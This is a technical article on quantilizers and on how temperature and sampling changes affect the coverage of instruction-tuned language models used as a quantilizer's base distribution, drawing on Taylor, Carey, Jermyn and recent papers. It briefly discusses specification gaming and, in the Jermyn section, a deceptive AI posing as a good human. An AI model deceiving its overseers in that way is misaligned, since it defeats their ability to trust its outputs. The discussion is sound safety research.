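# Raising Temperature and Adjusting Sampling to Restore Coverage in Tuned Language Models Used as a Quantilizer's Base

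## Quantilizers and the coverage a tuned model loses

A quantilizer is a decision procedure that ranks the outputs of a trusted source by a utility score and returns a random one from the best-scoring fraction. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper as an alternative to the expected utility maximizer, an idealised agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. The paper's abstract, which MIRI's *New paper* reprints, gives the example of a maximizer that is set to win money on the stock market and whose score leaves out whether it causes a crash. The operators care about a crash, and a search for ever higher scores tends to find the actions where such an omission matters most. A quantilizer searches less hard and stays closer to behaviour that someone already has reason to trust.

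Large language models have made quantilizers easier to try, because anyone can draw as many samples from a model as their budget allows. Most models in public use have gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good answers. Tuning makes harmful outputs rarer, but it also narrows the range of good ones. A developer can try to widen the range again during sampling, most simply by raising the temperature setting, which flattens the model's probabilities. Whether a quantilizer can still rely on the widened source depends on the terms of its guarantee.

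### The bound and its proof

A quantilizer needs a base distribution γ over outputs, a utility score U, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. Let M be the lowest score such that the outputs scoring above M have a total probability of at most q under γ. The quantilizer then returns each output x with probability

$$Q(x) = \begin{cases} \gamma(x)/q & \text{if } U(x) > M \\ 0 & \text{if } U(x) < M \end{cases}$$

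and outputs that score exactly M share whatever probability remains. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides that remainder in proportion to γ, while Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, puts tied outputs in an arbitrary order. With q = 1 the quantilizer simply samples from γ. As q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximizer that chooses only among outputs γ can produce.

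Now let c(x) be the cost of an output, a non-negative measure of harm that the score may miss. Taylor's theorem holds for every such cost:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

The proof relies on the inequality Q(x) ≤ γ(x)/q, which means that no output is more than 1/q times as likely under the quantilizer as under γ. The ratio Q(x)/γ(x) is exactly 1/q for outputs scoring above the threshold M and zero for those scoring below it. At the threshold, the ratio is at most 1/q because outputs scoring M or more have a total probability of at least q under γ, so those scoring exactly M can make up the rest of the quantilizer's distribution without exceeding that ratio. Since c(x) is never negative, multiplying both sides of the inequality by c(x) preserves it, and summing over all outputs then gives the bound.

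Suppose that γ produces one harmful output with probability 0.001, that this output does 1 unit of harm, and that all other outputs do none. The expected harm under γ is 0.001. For a quantilizer with q = 0.1, the bound is 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, so the chance of harm is at most one in a hundred. The chance is exactly that if the harmful output scores in the top tenth, and zero if it scores below the threshold. Whoever runs the quantilizer doesn't need to know the harmful output's score or even what it looks like, as long as they are right about the 0.001. But the bound rises quickly as q shrinks. MIRI gives the multiplier for q = 0.01 as 100, and at q = 0.001 the bound in this example is 1, which guarantees nothing.

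Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better on the same information. Suppose an adversary can choose any cost function whose expected value under γ is at most k. Against a sampling strategy S, the adversary finds the output x where S(x)/γ(x) is largest and assigns it a cost of k/γ(x), leaving no cost for other outputs. If that largest ratio is t, the expected cost under S is tk, so limiting the worst case to tk requires keeping every ratio at or below t. The strategy with the most utility under this cap gives the best-scoring outputs t times their probability under γ, working down from the top until the probability runs out. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/t. If S can return an output that γ cannot produce, the adversary can assign that output an unlimited cost, so the expected cost under S has no bound.

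Taylor's January 2016 post *Another view of quantilizers* interprets the same mathematics as an answer to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its objective once someone optimizes for it. Here the score is an estimate of true utility that, on average over γ, does not overshoot by much. The estimate may still be very wrong on an output that γ rarely produces, because such an output has little effect on the average, so a cautious agent should not rely heavily on any one of them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) finds quantilizers appealing because they make it possible to specify a safe class of actions without trusting any single action in it. It also warns that adjusting the fraction can seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

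The bound covers only one decision. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, probably because the ratios multiply across decisions. If the harm depends on a series of ten choices, and a quantilizer makes each one separately at q = 0.1, the ratio for the whole series can reach ten billion. Quantilizing a language model's complete outputs is therefore much safer than quantilizing single words.

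### Conditions on the hidden cost

Taylor's theorem assumes that anything the score misses is harmful. Carey's framework drops that assumption and treats true performance as the score plus a hidden part. Its base distribution consists of human demonstrations whose hidden part averages no worse than −k. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer guarantees at least its own average score minus k/q, and no strategy has a higher guaranteed minimum. If the hidden part can be positive but never exceeds c, the guaranteed minimum drops by a further c(1 − q)/q, and quantilizing is still the best choice.

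Other assumptions about hidden gains and losses favour other strategies. If hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, either maximizing the score or imitating the demonstrations gives a better guarantee than anything in between. If neither is limited, only imitation has a guarantee. This is because demonstrations can look acceptable on average when rare, very large benefits offset rare, very large harms, and selecting by score may discard the benefits and keep the harms. For a language model, a limit on hidden gains is plausible when the score already captures most of what makes an answer good, and less plausible when it captures only, say, fluency.

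Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed score and human play data to imitate. In all three, a maximizer exploited the flaw and did badly on the true measure, and the quantilizers beat it. They clearly beat plain imitation only with a hopping robot, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation with a car stuck between two hills and with video pinball, although pinball was the one task where the theory offered a guarantee. The abstract reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines, which is more favorable than these results. The results do not contradict the theorem, which sets a lower bound on performance but does not guarantee beating γ. Carey points out that his quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution and only approximated the ideal selection from it. The pinball data contained 380 recorded trajectories, of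 which the top hundredth is about four.

### Best-of-N sampling and Jermyn's objection

The forum entry *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. With a language model, however, it is easy to approximate one with best-of-N sampling, which draws N = 1/q outputs from γ, scores them all and returns the best. The quantilizer's bound still holds, because an output x can be returned only if it is drawn, which happens with probability at most Nγ(x). The expected harm is therefore at most N times the expected harm under γ. However, the approximation loses some utility. With ten draws, there is a 35 percent chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that none comes from the top tenth, so the output returned comes from lower down. Drawing a thousand outputs and returning a random one of the best hundred keeps the same tenfold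 limit and much more reliably gives an output in or near the true top tenth.

Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, doubted that quantilizing a generative model is worthwhile. Nobody can write down a trusted γ explicitly, so the natural substitute is a model trained on human text, with a prompt describing a good person doing the task. A single sample from it is roughly as safe and as capable as a good person. Selecting for more capability means moving towards outputs with low probability under the model. Those include the work of exceptionally able people, whose inventions may do unintended damage, and text from a deceptive AI posing as an able and good human. On this argument, a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to about the extent that it is more powerful. It also needs much more computation, since picking the best tenth takes ten samples for 3.3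 bits of selection, and picking the best thousandth takes a thousand samples for about 10 bits. Jermyn thought that computation would probably be better used to train a bigger model for longer.

A commenter replied that this was the wrong comparison, because a quantilizer is meant to be safer than systems that are not generative models, in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter expected the statistical drawbacks of filtering to matter less than an unsafe training distribution, and suggested that training a student model on the filtered data might avoid the need to filter at run time. The reply seems right about the comparison. A developer who wants high-scoring outputs will select for them somehow, and unrestrained optimization of the same score does not limit how likely any one output can become. But the reply's argument depends entirely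 on γ.

The theorem's guarantee requires only that the hidden cost have a finite average under γ. Another comment on Jermyn's post claimed that the guarantee fails if the cost has no upper limit. That is stricter than the theorem, but the concern is reasonable in practice, because no amount of sampling can establish the average if an output too rare to appear in the samples could do unlimited damage.

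### What tuning does to the distribution

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a number, the logit $z_i$, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The sampler draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the output. The output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. T is the temperature, and at T = 1 the probabilities are the ones the model learned. Using any other value is equivalent to raising each learned probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to one. At T = 2, for example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 move to about 0.91 and 0.09. Values below 1 shift probability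 towards the most likely tokens.

The pretrained model has learned to predict every sort of text that people write, including fraud and abuse. Instruction tuning shifts its probabilities towards helpful answers. Preference training often follows, and raises the probability of answers that human raters prefer, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. At the exact optimum of that objective, each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is its reward and β is the weight of the penalty. If one answer's reward is 7β lower than another's, its probability relative to the other falls by a factor of about 1,100. Developers want this to happen to harmful answers, but it can also happen to a harmless answer in an unusual style or a sound solution that uses an unfashionable method.

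A tuned model is attractive as a quantilizer's base because a lower rate of harmful outputs allows a smaller q under the same bound. Suppose a developer accepts at most a one percent chance of harm. If the pretrained model produces harmful outputs one percent of the time, q has to be 1, which means no selection. If tuning cuts that rate to 0.1 percent, the developer can set q to 0.1 and select from the top tenth of outputs. The tuned model also attempts the task on request, without a prompt about a good person.

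### Rare outputs and impossible ones

The developer gives up coverage, which is the share of a reference set of valid outputs that a model produces within a feasible number of samples. If a problem has twenty known solutions and five hundred samples turn up six of them, coverage is 30 percent. The size of the loss in real models has to be measured, but its effect on a quantilizer follows from the definitions. Best-of-N can select only outputs that were sampled. If a good solution has a probability of 0.002 in the pretrained model, a thousand draws will include it at least once 86 percent of the time. If tuning lowers its probability to one in a million, that figure falls to 0.1 percent, and a 95 percent chance of drawing it at least once would take about three million draws.

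Unlimited sampling would not solve the problem at a fixed q either. The inequality Q(x) ≤ γ(x)/q applies to good outputs as well as harmful ones. With q = 0.1, even an exact quantilizer returns a solution that has a one-in-a-million probability under γ with probability at most one in a hundred thousand, however highly the solution scores. A smaller q would raise that limit, but it would raise the limit on every harmful output by the same factor.

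Still, tuning has not deleted the solution. The exponential function is never zero, so softmax gives every token with a finite logit a positive probability, and every finite string of such tokens has one too. A probability becomes exactly zero only through rounding in the computer's arithmetic or a sampler that deliberately cuts tokens off. An output that is too rare to appear in the number of samples one can draw is effectively absent, but sampling settings can still make it more likely. Sampling at temperature 2, for example, takes the square root of each token's probability before rescaling, which turns one in a million into one in a thousand but leaves zero at zero. Most of the harmful outputs that tuning suppressed are also rare but still possible. The remaining questions are whether changing the sampling settings can make the useful outputs common enough to sample, and whether a quantilizer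 can still trust the resulting distribution.

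## Which kinds of lost coverage a higher temperature can restore

Raising the temperature applies the same formula to every output, whatever made that output rare, so how much coverage it restores depends on how tuning changed the probabilities. For example, suppose a prompt has four possible outputs, A, B, C and D, to which the pretrained model gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For simplicity, this example applies the temperature to the probabilities of complete outputs. Real systems apply it to each next token, which gives different results.

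### Sharpening

The easiest change to reverse is sharpening, which raises every probability to the same power above 1 and rescales. If A, B, C and D have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, squaring and rescaling raises A to 0.533, leaves B at 0.3, and cuts C to 0.133 and D to 0.033. Sampling at T = 2 takes square roots and rescales, which restores the original probabilities exactly. For any power, the temperature that undoes the sharpening equals the power.

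Preference training that penalises drift from the starting model with weight β can sharpen the model's distribution. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows that if the reward is the starting model's own log-probability, the optimum is the starting distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β, so β = 1 squares it. Human raters may unintentionally supply part of such a reward. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a finding that annotators tend to favour responses that are more likely under a pretrained model, even among equally correct ones.

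Some evidence from reinforcement learning also looks like sharpening. Tomihari and Sato cite experiments by Yue and colleagues in which models trained on problems with checkable answers often outperformed their predecessors when given a few attempts but could do worse when given many. This would happen if training had concentrated probability on solutions that were already common. But they also cite work by Liu and colleagues in which models trained for longer kept their advantage even when given many attempts, so sharpening can't fully explain the effects of reinforcement learning.

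### Reward tilts

Most rewards favour particular outputs for reasons unrelated to how likely those outputs were before tuning. Suppose tuning multiplies the weight of A by ten and leaves the other three outputs unchanged. After rescaling, A has 87 percent of the probability.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Tuned model, T = 1 | 0.870 | 0.065 | 0.043 | 0.022 |
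| Tuned model, T = 2 | 0.604 | 0.165 | 0.135 | 0.096 |
| Tuned model, T = 4 | 0.418 | 0.219 | 0.198 | 0.166 |
| Tuned model, T = 8 | 0.329 | 0.238 | 0.226 | 0.207 |

At T = 4, A is close to its pretrained probability, but B, C and D are much closer to one another than they were in the pretrained model. D is near its pretrained probability at T = 2 and overshoots it by T = 4. B never returns to 0.3, because its probability only approaches 0.25 from below as the temperature grows.

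The reason is that preference training, at its optimum, multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, a result that *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Write $p_0(y)$ for the starting model's probability of output y, π(y) for the tuned model's, and r(y) for the reward. Training maximizes

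$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

under the condition that the probabilities sum to one. Adding a Lagrange multiplier λ for that condition and setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0,$$

so log π(y) equals log $p_0(y)$ + r(y)/β plus a constant. Applying a temperature raises both the starting probability and the reward factor to the power 1/T:

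$$\pi_T(y) \;\propto\; p_0(y)^{1/T}\; e^{r(y)/(\beta T)}$$

The developer wants to weaken the reward factor, and raising the temperature to T = 4 shrinks the tenfold boost for A to 1.8. But it also flattens the starting probabilities. B was three times as likely as D in the pretrained model, and at T = 4 it is only 1.3 times as likely. Removing the boost without this flattening would require the pretrained model's probabilities as a second input.

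Real tuning probably mixes sharpening with a tilt. Suppose that the reward is k times the starting log-probability plus some other part s(y). The optimum is then proportional to $p_0(y)^{1+k/\beta}\,e^{s(y)/\beta}$, and sampling at T = 1 + k/β turns it into

$$p_0(y)\; e^{s(y)/(\beta+k)}$$

This temperature restores the pretrained proportions exactly and leaves a weaker version of the remaining tilt. A higher temperature weakens the tilt further but also flattens the pretrained proportions. Raising the temperature works best when raters mostly rewarded familiar outputs and the increase is just enough to undo that preference.

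In a real model, D stands for everything to which the pretrained model gave a low probability. Most of that is bad text, so D's overshoot is undesirable even if it helps coverage.

### Changed rankings and outputs too rare to draw

Suppose the tenfold boost goes to C instead. The tuned probabilities become 0.143 for A, 0.107 for B, 0.714 for C and 0.036 for D. C remains the most likely output at every temperature. At T = 4, for example, C has a probability of 0.36 and A has 0.24. Since the most likely of four outputs must have a probability of at least 0.25, no temperature can return C to its original 0.2.

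A reward changes the ranking of two outputs when the less likely one's reward exceeds the other's by more than β times the logarithm of their probability ratio. Developers often want this. If the pretrained model responds to a request with an insult more often than with an answer, tuning should reverse the two, and it helps that whole-output temperature can't undo this. But temperature also can't raise the rank of a good but unfashionable solution that raters happened to mark down.

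Finally, tuning might leave A, B and C in their old proportions and cut D to one in a million. If a set of outputs has total probability ε, the chance that M independent samples include at least one of them is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^M \;\le\; M\varepsilon$$

and for D with a thousand samples this is at most one in a thousand. With only four outputs in the world, temperature deals with the problem easily. At T = 2, D has a probability of about 0.0006, and a thousand samples include it 44 percent of the time. At T = 4 they include it about fourteen times on average.

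Language models have far more than four possible outputs. Suppose that three good answers share almost all the probability, one rare solution has a probability of one in a million, and a million nonsensical outputs have one in a billion each, for a total of 0.1 percent. At T = 2, the rare solution's probability rises about thirtyfold, to 0.00003, but nonsense rises to 95 percent of all samples. The solution's probability peaks at about 0.000046 near T = 1.6, where 61 percent of samples are nonsense and a thousand samples have less than a 5 percent chance of including the solution. At higher temperatures its probability falls again, because the million nonsensical outputs take up more of the total.

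A developer with access to both models' probabilities can check which changes took place by scoring a set of known good solutions under each model and plotting the tuned log-probabilities against the pretrained ones. Pure sharpening puts the points on a straight line, and the slope of the line is the temperature that undoes it. A reward tilt scatters the points, and a downward slope between two points means the tuned model ranks those two solutions in the opposite order. Solutions at the very bottom of the plot are effectively absent from the tuned model.

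### The limits of whole-output temperature

Skobelev and colleagues are mainly concerned with how fine-tuning affects the chance that two independent answers coincide, but an appendix of their paper proves general limits on temperature. The basic fact is that for any two outputs a and b,

$$\log\frac{\pi_T(a)}{\pi_T(b)} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}$$

Raising the temperature shrinks the log-odds between any two outputs by the same factor. Positive probabilities therefore stay positive, zero probabilities stay zero, and the ranking of outputs doesn't change. Temperature can reproduce a target distribution only if the target's log-probabilities are a linear function of the model's, with a positive slope. A higher temperature can therefore undo tuning that only sharpened the original distribution, but in general it can't undo tuning that reweighted outputs by an arbitrary reward.

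The appendix also works out how much diversity temperature can produce. Its measure is the inverse of the probability that two independent outputs are identical:

$$N_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_y \pi(y)^2}$$

For K equally likely outputs, $N_2$ equals K, so it acts as an effective number of outputs. Unless all outputs are equally likely, raising the temperature from zero increases $N_2$ continuously from the number of outputs tied for most likely (usually one) towards the number with positive probability, so every value in between is reached at some temperature. How quickly $N_2$ increases depends on how widely the log-probabilities vary, so the same increase in temperature can greatly change one prompt's outputs and barely affect another's.

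A temperature can restore the right amount of diversity and still give the wrong distribution. The pretrained probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have an effective number of 3.3. After the tilt towards A, a temperature of about 3.6 gives the same effective number, but the probabilities are 0.44, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.16. Skobelev and colleagues give a starker example with six outcomes. The model's probabilities decline steadily from 0.50 to 0.02, while the target puts 0.30 on the first outcome, 0.25 on the fifth, 0.30 on the sixth and 0.05 on each of the rest. Some temperature matches the target's effective number of 4, but none makes the sixth outcome more likely than the second. A developer who tunes the temperature until a diversity score looks right could easily miss the mismatch.

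Temperature also has no information about which rare outputs are valid. If $U_v$ is the set of valid rare outputs and $U_i$ the set of invalid ones, then

$$\frac{\pi_T(U_v)}{\pi_T(U_i)} = \frac{\sum_{y\in U_v}\pi(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y\in U_i}\pi(y)^{1/T}}$$

and this ratio can move in either direction. The direction is easier to see if the outputs within each set are equally likely. Let the valid set contain $n_v$ outputs with total probability $m_v$, and the invalid set $n_i$ outputs with total probability $m_i$. The ratio is then

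$$\left(\frac{m_v}{m_i}\right)^{1/T}\left(\frac{n_v}{n_i}\right)^{1-1/T}$$

At T = 1, the chance of sampling from a set depends only on the probabilities the model gives the outputs in it. As T grows, that chance depends more on how many outputs the set contains. There are usually many more ways to write a broken program than a working one, so on most tasks the invalid set gains more. The exception would be a task with many acceptable outputs and few unacceptable ones, such as naming a café.

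The appendix's formal result on effective absence concerns a series of models in which the missing probability ε shrinks faster than the number of samples M grows. For any one model, the result reduces to the bound Mε, with ε measured at the temperature in use. Whether an output is effectively absent therefore has to be determined separately for each temperature and sample budget.

### Token-by-token temperature

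All of these results concern complete outputs. Sampling from them directly would require raising every possible text's probability to the power 1/T and adding up the results, which is impossible for a real model. Systems apply the temperature to each next token in turn, and this gives the output y a probability of

$$\frac{\pi(y)^{1/T}}{\prod_t Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_a \pi(a \mid y_{<t})^{1/T}$$

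where $y_{<t}$ is the text before step t and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Whole-output temperature divides every output by the same constant. Token-by-token temperature divides each output by its own product, which depends on the steps it passed through. For T above 1, $Z_t$ is 1 when the next token is certain and grows as more tokens become plausible. At T = 2, a step with a hundred equally likely continuations divides the result by 10. Outputs that pass through many open choices lose out to short and predictable ones.

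Skobelev and colleagues give a small example in which this reverses the purpose of raising the temperature. A model ends its text immediately with probability 0.4 and continues with probability 0.6, in which case it picks one of a hundred equally likely endings. Two independent outputs are identical with probability

$$0.4^2 + 0.6^2 \times 0.01 = 0.1636$$

Raising the temperature token by token moves the initial choice towards fifty-fifty but leaves the hundred endings unchanged, since they were already equally likely. The chance that two outputs are identical therefore rises towards 0.5² + 0.5² × 0.01 = 0.2525. At T = 2, token-by-token temperature raises this chance to 0.205, whereas whole-output temperature lowers it to about 0.014 because the hundred long outputs together outweigh the single short one.

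The example is artificial, but its cause is common, because any model that can stop early, refuse or fall back on a stock phrase has such a branch. Skobelev and colleagues also cite measurements by Arnold and colleagues on real models, in which raising the token-by-token temperature sometimes made the outputs more likely on average under the original model, which raising the whole-output temperature can never do.

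Tomihari and Sato give a formula for the gap between the two methods. At any step, compare two candidate tokens a and b. Switching from the token-by-token version to the whole-output version multiplies the odds of a against b by

$$e^{(1-\alpha)\left(H_\alpha(a)-H_\alpha(b)\right)}, \qquad \alpha = 1/T$$

where $H_\alpha$ is the Rényi entropy of what follows each token, a measure of how widely the continuations spread. They prove this for sharpening, where α is above 1 and whole-output sampling favours tokens that lead to predictable text. The same algebra holds when α is below 1, but the sign changes, so whole-output temperature favours tokens that lead to varied text. In the end-of-text example at T = 2, the formula gives a factor of 10 in favour of continuing. Computing it for a real model would require knowing everything that could follow each token, which is why the authors conclude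 that cheap local corrections can't close the gap.

This affects even sharpening, which temperature can otherwise reverse exactly. Suppose the model in the example is the pretrained one, and tuning squares the probabilities of its complete outputs and renormalizes them. The immediate ending then has a probability of 0.978, and the hundred long outputs share the remaining 0.022. Whole-output sampling at T = 2 restores their original 0.6. Token-by-token sampling at T = 2 gives them only 0.13, and no temperature can give them more than 0.5. If tuning had squared the probabilities of individual tokens instead, token-by-token sampling at T = 2 would have restored the original probabilities. A developer therefore needs to know whether tuning sharpened the distribution over whole outputs or over individual tokens.

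Token-by-token temperature can also change the ranking of complete outputs. If continuing in the example instead leads to one standard ending with probability 0.9 and to ninety-nine rare endings that share the rest, the standard long output starts with a probability of 0.54, ahead of the immediate ending at 0.4. At a token-by-token temperature of 2, the immediate ending rises to 0.45, while the standard long output falls to 0.13 because the rare endings take most of the probability that follows the decision to continue.

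### Why recall can rise and then fall

Probability leaks into rare continuations at every step of a long text. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, study the effect of this leak on precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's output that is plausible under a reference distribution P, such as human writing. Recall is the share of P that the model covers. Random strings can raise a diversity score, but they don't count towards recall.

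The simplest definition of recall asks whether the model can produce an output at all. That would be useless here, because softmax gives every output some probability at every temperature. The authors therefore use a graded version with a parameter λ:

$$\text{precision}_\lambda = \sum_x \min\big(\lambda P(x),\, \pi(x)\big), \qquad \text{recall}_\lambda = \sum_x \min\big(P(x),\, \pi(x)/\lambda\big)$$

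A low λ suits recall. With λ = 0.1, an output counts in full if the model gives it at least a tenth of its reference probability, and proportionally less if the model gives it less. A high λ suits precision, because the formula then approaches the total probability that the model puts on outputs the reference allows. With the four pretrained probabilities as the reference and λ = 0.5, the tilt towards A lowers recall to 0.66, and raising the temperature to T = 4 restores it to 1. The measure does not penalize the distortion that remains, which is reasonable if the only goal is for every valid output to turn up.

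Their general theorem limits how well any model can do at high temperature. Let V be the size of the vocabulary, L the length of the text in tokens, |Supp(P)| the number of texts that the reference allows, and Z the largest gap between any two of the model's logits at one step. Then

$$\text{recall}_\lambda \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{|\mathrm{Supp}(P)|}{V^L}\; e^{ZL/T}$$

and the same expression without 1/λ limits precision. The proof is short. At temperature T, every token has at least $e^{-Z/T}$ times the weight of the leading one, so no token can have a probability above $e^{Z/T}/V$. Multiplying over L steps limits the probability of any one text, and adding up over the allowed texts gives the bound.

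Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, 100 of them are acceptable at each step, and Z is 20. At T = 1 the bound on precision is far above 1, so it rules nothing out. It falls below 1 at about T = 2.9. At T = 4 each step contributes a factor of 0.15, and after ten tokens precision is at most five in a billion. The theorem proves that quality and coverage eventually collapse when acceptable text is sparse, but it gives little information about the moderate temperatures that people use.

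One analysis considers an idealised model that makes two kinds of mistake. At one step it favours some acceptable tokens and neglects others, and at another it leaks a little probability onto unacceptable tokens. It is perfect at every other step. A higher temperature raises recall by evening out the probabilities of the acceptable tokens, but lowers it by enlarging the leak. The useful quantity is the product of the probability that the model gives to the neglected tokens and the probability that it keeps on acceptable tokens at the leaky step.

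Suppose half of the 100 acceptable tokens are neglected and share 1 percent of the probability, while the 99,900 unacceptable tokens share a leak of 0.1 percent. At T = 1, the model produces an acceptable text with a neglected token 1 percent of the time. This rate peaks at about 4.9 percent near T = 1.8, then falls to 1.6 percent at T = 3 and 0.4 percent at T = 5. At the peak, the leak has already grown to about 32 percent.

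Verine and colleagues prove that recall behaves this way when the leak at T = 1 is below a threshold. This threshold is close to 1 when the vocabulary is much larger than the set of acceptable tokens. Above the threshold, a higher temperature keeps helping, because the model is so inaccurate that choosing tokens at random would do better. They also give a condition under which recall ends up lower than at T = 1, and these numbers satisfy it.

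Their model leaks at a single step, but real texts have many such steps. Extending the example to fifty leaky steps moves the peak down to about T = 1.15 and reduces the gain from fivefold to about 1.4-fold. Long outputs therefore leave much less room for raising the temperature than short ones, at least when errors at one step can't be repaired at the next.

### Experiments with temperature and training

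Verine and colleagues tested whether acceptable text is sparse by using a strong Llama model as a stand-in for the reference and counting how many tokens it needed to cover most of the probability. For competitive programming problems, 0.03 percent of the vocabulary covered 90 percent of the probability, and about 8 percent covered 99 percent. For stories, the figures were 3.9 and 25 percent. These are averages over the step in each text that needed the most tokens, so typical steps are sparser. The estimate assumes that the tokens a good model makes likely are the acceptable ones.

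The cleanest test of the theory used a small transformer trained to write multiplications of two-digit numbers modulo 97. Some leading digits were deliberately made rare in its training data. Every valid output was known, so recall could be measured directly as the share of valid number pairs that appeared among the samples. Recall rose with the temperature, peaked, and then fell to zero, as the analysis predicts.

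Results on realistic tasks were less encouraging. The study sampled solutions to 165 competition problems from instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, before and after further reinforcement learning that rewarded code for running correctly. As temperature rose from 0.2 to 2, recall improved little or not at all before declining. The reinforcement learning had raised precision and lowered recall. Stories written from short prompts showed the same pattern. For these, the study represented 2,000 texts as points in an embedding space and measured how many human stories lay near the model's stories. The output of a Llama model instruction-tuned for the study sometimes degenerated even at T = 1, so most experiments sampled it at 0.5.

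Nucleus sampling, which cuts off the least likely tokens at each step, lowered recall on the stories from 8.6 percent to 5.8 percent when it kept 90 percent of the probability, and to 0.1 percent when it kept half. A method that adjusts the temperature during generation did no better than ordinary sampling.

The authors conclude that a model must learn broad coverage in training before temperature can trade it against precision. Standard training minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the training text, with equal weight on every token. They propose three losses that change the weights:

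- TruncR trains only on examples to which the model currently gives a low likelihood.
- c-Div multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for it, raised to a negative power, so tokens that the model neglects count for more.
- λ-PR targets a chosen point on the curve of precision against recall, partly by ignoring tokens that the model already makes likely enough.

On stories, λ-PR raised the recall of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model from 8.9 to 12.6 percent with almost no loss of precision. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised recall from 8.1 to 19 percent, but precision fell from 77 to 60 percent. On multiplication, models trained with c-Div had better combinations of precision and recall across the whole range of temperatures, which supports the advice to train for coverage first and lower the temperature afterwards.

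In the code results, precision is the chance that one attempt solves a problem, and recall is the gain from allowing a hundred attempts, so a model can raise its recall simply by getting worse at its first attempt. On a set of simple Python problems, Olmo with standard training scored 42 percent on precision and 36.6 percent on recall, so it solved about 79 percent of problems within a hundred attempts. With c-Div, recall rose to 46.1 percent but precision fell to 30.1 percent, for a total of about 76 percent. With λ-PR, the total was about 55 percent. Only the larger instruction-tuned Llama model solved more problems in total with the new losses, at roughly 50 to 52 percent against 48 percent with standard training. Best-of-N selection needs at least one good output among its samples, so the total is the relevant measure for it, and by that measure the case for the new losses is mixed.

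Verine and colleagues also report that training with these losses can be less stable in practice than standard training. Retraining for recall creates another problem for someone building a quantilizer, because it produces a new model and any estimate of how often the old one caused harm no longer applies.

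## What temperature sweeps on tuned models have measured

Most temperature experiments report whether a tuned model's outputs become more varied as temperature rises. Whether the extra variety restores lost coverage depends on what tuning removed, and estimates of that loss differ widely with the task and the standard of comparison.

### How much variety tuning removes

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured the loss by giving models a probability distribution and asking them to draw from it. A prompt might ask for A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Each call produced one answer, and the researchers made 200 separate calls for each target. They then computed the total variation distance between the target P and the observed frequencies Q:

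$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. A model that always answers A scores 0.3 on the 70/30 target, and a model that always picks the same one of five equally likely numbers scores 0.8. With 200 calls, even a perfect sampler would score about 0.06 on the five numbers by chance.

The comparison covered pretrained and tuned versions of three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, all at T = 1. The five targets were a uniform choice among five numbers, a fair coin, the 70/30 choice and two uneven distributions over five options. With tuning, the average distance to the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. A model that always gave the most likely answer would also score 0.54, so tuned Qwen had almost no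 variety left on these prompts.

The pretrained models were unreliable too. All three missed both uneven five-way targets by at least 0.30, and on the 70/30 choice pretrained Llama missed by 0.15 while tuned Llama missed by only 0.02. So even a temperature that exactly restored a pretrained model's behaviour would leave an average error of about 0.2.

Some of the gap may come from the prompts. Pretrained models often fail to follow a bare instruction, so the researchers showed them three worked examples, while the tuned models received only the request in their usual chat format. A further experiment kept the prompt fixed and added a growing fraction of the change made by tuning to the pretrained weights. For Qwen, the distance rose from 0.198 with none of the change to 0.459 with all of it. That gap is 0.26, compared with 0.34 when the prompts differed, so most of Qwen's loss comes from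 the weights. Adding 125 percent of the change raised the distance to 0.519.

In the OLMo 2 family, whose developers released a version after each stage of tuning, the loss built up gradually. The distance rose from 0.236 for the pretrained model to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. More training doesn't always increase the distance. A version of Qwen2.5 with much more pretraining on code scored 0.168, slightly better than the original's 0.203.

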